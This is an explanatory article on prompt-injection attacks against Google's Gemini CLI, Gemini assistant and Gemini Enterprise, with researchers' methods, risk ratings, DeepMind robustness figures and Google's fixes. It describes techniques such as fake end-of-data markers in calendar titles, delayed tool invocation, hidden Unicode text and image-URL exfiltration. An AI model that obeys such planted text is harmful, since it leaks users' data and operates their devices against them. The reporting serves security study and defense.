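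Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI applied allow-lists in yolo mode and required explicit trust for folders in headless mode. With folder trust enabled, the tool now stops with an error if nobody has marked the folder as trusted, but a missing allow-list did not cause an error. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, found that Google's issue-labeling agents still used an old name for the allow-list setting. The new version ignored the old name without a warning, so yolo mode allowed everything again.

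Before he noticed this, Lisichkin had tried to steal a cloud credential using only the two tools on the list, one for reading files and one for printing text. He got about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long before the model lost track. With unrestricted commands, the agent could send the whole credential file to his server. Because the permissions were too broad, an attacker could use that file to gain control of a Google Cloud project. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for this automation, but it had also given other organizations a setup script with the same permissions. Pillar had again loosened the agent's instructions for its test.

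Pillar reported the problem on 11 June 2026. The first fixes appeared by 17 June, and Google confirmed on 14 August that it had resolved the issue. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) listed another critical flaw in Gemini CLI, classed as improper input validation.

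## Calendar invitations, emails and shared documents as routes into Gemini

Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI worked only if a developer opened a stranger's code. With the Gemini assistant, an attacker can send malicious text straight to the victim, because the assistant reads calendars, mailboxes and shared files that other people can add to. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed how much an attacker could do this way. The three researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, published it in August.

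The researchers' attacks required little more than the victim's email address. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject of an email, and Gemini read them when the victim asked about upcoming events or recent messages. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email, so some users' settings would have kept a stranger's invitation off their calendars. The researchers expect most people to keep the default setting. They also note that a spouse, boss or colleague who wanted to track someone would already be a known sender.

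### How a calendar title opened the windows

Gemini uses a coordinating model, called the orchestrator, and several specialized agents. The orchestrator responds to the user, plans the task and assigns parts of it to the agents. One handles Google Calendar, for example, and another handles Google Home, which controls smart-home devices. Google had put two barriers between the agents. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, and each agent kept its working context private, passing only its output to the orchestrator.

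The Calendar agent's output was the weak point. When a user asks for the week's events, the agent has to return their titles, and a title can contain an attacker's instructions. Those instructions then enter the context of the orchestrator, which can launch any agent.

The researchers exploited this with delayed invocation, in which an injected instruction triggers a tool call only after a later, ordinary message from the user. Their calendar title began with text that imitated the end of the calendar data, much as Tenable's injection had closed a field in a log. The rest of the title was an instruction for Gemini to open the windows through Google Home once the user said thanks. When the user asked about upcoming events and thanked Gemini for listing them, the orchestrator launched the Home agent, which opened the windows.

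The Calendar agent never launched the Home agent, so the rule against agents launching each other did not stop the attack. The delay probably mattered because the tool call came after a message from the user, which made it look less like one agent launching another.

### Fourteen threats in five classes

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 threats and rate the risk of each. They group them by how far the planted text gets:

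| Class | What happens | Threats and the researchers' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term context poisoning | The text changes Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters Gemini's saved information and affects later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
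| Automatic agent invocation | One agent reads the text and another acts on it | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video through Zoom (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

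Attacks in the last class extend beyond Gemini. The researchers made Gemini open a web page, which revealed the phone's IP address and therefore its approximate location. In another test, the page's web address included the titles of six of the user's meetings.

"Invitation Is All You Need" adapts its threat ratings from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact rating is the highest of its ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, skill, knowledge, preparation time and opportunities, and how much the victim has to do. Using the values given in the text, most of the attacks average 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

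None of the six scores measures how often Gemini obeys the planted text, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. The scale also rates a moderate harm as high risk if the attack is easy enough, which is why switching someone's lights on and off counts as high risk.

The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in its list, 10 of the 14 threats do, or 71%. The difference probably comes from the table of results, which lists the Zoom attack twice, once for an invitation and once for an email. The table therefore has 15 rows, and 11 of them, or 73%, are rated high or critical.

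More importantly, the researchers did not demonstrate all 14 threats in the paper. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier blog post by Johann Rehberger, who had planted text in Gemini's saved information. They infer phishing from their spam test, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. They argue that the email leak could be extended into a worm that sends itself to the victim's contacts, but they did not build one. Of the remaining 11 threats, eight are rated high or worse, which is again 73%. On the project's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair state that they demonstrated all the attacks with a calendar invitation, although the paper's email leak used the subject line of an email.

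The researchers also estimate that their proposed defenses would reduce every risk to between very low and medium. These defenses include isolating the agents more strictly, requiring confirmation before further tool calls, and comparing what Gemini does with and without the outside material. The estimate assumes that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialized processors, months of work and detailed knowledge of the defenses. These assumptions bring the average likelihood down to 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". Raising any of the six scores in that average by one point would return the six most harmful threats to high risk. The estimate is not based on a test of the proposed defenses or of Google's own.

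### How Google responded

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, met the researchers on 6 March, and sent a statement for the paper on 26 June. By then, it had strengthened three of the layers of defense it described that month by extending user confirmation to risky operations that involve Workspace data, multiple applications or home devices, improving its detection of unsafe links, and deploying content classifiers. Google then reran the researchers' prompts and many variations, and reported that the defenses withstood them.

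The statement's description of the techniques as "theoretical" is odd, because the researchers had run most of them on Google's live products, though only on their own accounts.

User confirmation is the most relevant change for the windows attack. Gemini may still read the title and try to launch the Home agent, but it now asks the user before opening the windows, and a user who has only said "thank you" has good reason to refuse.

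### GeminiJack and company documents

The security company Noma found a related weakness in Gemini Enterprise, a version of the assistant that companies connect to their own email, calendars and documents. Noma published it as GeminiJack on 8 December 2025. Gemini Enterprise uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a customer's material for items relevant to a question and adds them to the text the model reads. The customer chooses in advance which sources the system can search, and those sources are then available for every question.

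Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attack. The attacker put hidden instructions in a shared document, an email or an invitation. When an employee later ran a routine search on a related topic, such as the company's budgets, Gemini retrieved the attacker's document. The instructions told Gemini to search for sensitive terms and put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the results to that server.

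The employee still received the information they had asked for, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. An attacker could have requested every document containing a word such as "salary" or "confidential" without knowing which documents the company had. The Gemini app's block on outside images evidently did not apply to Gemini Enterprise when Noma tested it.

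Noma calls the attack "zero-click", which is fair in that the victim did not have to click a link, open the attacker's document or even know that it existed. But the attack did nothing until an employee ran a relevant search, so SecurityWeek overstates the case in saying that it needed no user interaction. Nassi and colleagues faced the same question about their own attacks and chose "1/2-click", since people check their meetings and emails several times a day. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* notes that Noma sells a platform to "secure and govern your AI and Agents". This gives Noma a commercial reason to prefer the more alarming term.

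Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the findings accurately. Noma reported the flaw in May 2025 according to SecurityWeek, or in June according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Google had resolved it by November. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud search product. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products so that Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-based workflows as Gemini Enterprise.

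It's hard to tell how thorough this fix was. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* quotes Noma's blog post as saying that the fix "addresses the core issue" of confusing instructions with content. In the same article, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, says that Google has not disclosed the technical details and that Noma doesn't know what Google changed. Noma can therefore confirm that its own attack stopped working, but has little basis for saying that the fix addresses the core issue.

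### The invisible text that Google declined to fix

The security company FireTail reported to Google on 18 September 2025 that Gemini read hidden text in calendar invitations. FireTail wrote the text in invisible Unicode characters, a technique known as ASCII smuggling. In one test, the victim's calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini told the victim that the meeting was optional.

In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the FireTail researcher vict0ni reports that hidden text could also replace a calendar event's description, link and organizer. One test invitation named Barack Obama as the organizer. The victim did not have to accept the invitation for Gemini to read it.

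Google took no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google told FireTail this was not a security bug because the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person. FireTail's tests made Gemini give false information but, unlike the calendar attacks of Nassi and colleagues, did not make it leak data or operate a device. An attacker can also lie about a meeting in ordinary visible text.

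But Google had not applied this standard consistently. Earlier that year it had paid Tenable for the Cloud Assist flaw, where the demonstrated harm was also social engineering, through a phishing link in a log summary. Hidden characters also remove the victim's best chance of noticing the deception, since the calendar entry looks normal. The problem seems fixable. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip the characters out, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Removing them would not prevent prompt injection in general, but it would affect few users.

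### Google DeepMind's own tests

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published measurements of Gemini's resistance to such attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The researchers created artificial conversations that contained private details, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained planted text. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made a working tool call that sent the right details to the attacker, either in an email or in the description of a shared calendar event.

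The researchers used three automated methods that rewrote the planted text over many attempts, then tested the best version on conversations it had not been written for. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor Critic, produce ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random characters. Against Gemini 2.0 with no added defenses, creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The model was tested without the product's safeguards, but the low cost suggests that attackers may need less computing power than the cluster of processors in Nassi and colleagues' estimate.

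The following table shows how often the best attack obtained a passport number from Gemini 2.0 and from Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks:

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

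The training nearly eliminated attacks that used random characters, but was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. The strongest method still succeeded almost every time through the calendar. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, to test whether the resistance would carry over to unfamiliar tools, and it carried over only partly.

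These figures are for the fast "Flash" versions of the models, without the classifiers and confirmations that Google's products add, and they describe the best attack found rather than a typical one. They therefore show how much those other layers have to stop, not how often an attack on the Gemini app would succeed.

The researchers also reused 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. If they hadn't also written new attacks for Gemini 2.5, they would have overestimated its resistance. Google's rerun of Nassi and colleagues' prompts included variations, but its statement doesn't make clear whether anyone adapted the prompts to the new defenses.

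The best result came from combining the training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. This reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But such a warning is awkward in a real assistant, because users sometimes want the assistant to share their details, for example with a hotel. The researchers also suspect that the warning works unusually well in their tests, where the attacker needs only one tool call.

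More capable models will not necessarily solve the problem. Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that their general ability improved dramatically but their resistance to attack did not improve as much. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

### Attacks that got past the newer defenses

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published details of another attack that used a calendar invitation. When the user asked a routine question about their schedule, Gemini summarized their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In some companies' configurations, the attacker could see the new event, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

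The planted text evaded defenses that detect malicious prompts because it resembled a reasonable user request. Google's checks on links and images did not apply because the data never left through a web address. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack created the event without user interaction, so Gemini presumably did not ask for confirmation. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. The attack route was very similar to the calendar scenario that Google DeepMind had tested eight months earlier.

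SafeBreach, where Yair works, found a way around user confirmation. It reported the problem to Google in August 2025, the month the original paper came out, and published it in June 2026. The attack reached Gemini's voice assistant through notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) explains that what the user heard differed from what the assistant's security check processed, so the user could appear to authorize an action without knowing it. SafeBreach again demonstrated control of smart-home devices and Zoom calls, which confirmation was supposed to protect.

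Confirmation works only if the action the user thinks they are approving is the one the system will take, which is harder to ensure by voice than on a screen. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* notes that people rely especially on the voice assistant while driving. Google fixed the problem in mid-November 2025 by improving its content classifiers. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

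Google Cloud has since adopted another kind of check for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Before each of an agent's tool calls runs, the check compares it with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. In an attack like GeminiJack, such a check could flag a search for salaries as unnecessary for answering a question about budgets. SafeBreach's attack would be harder to catch, because there the system was wrong about what the user had approved.
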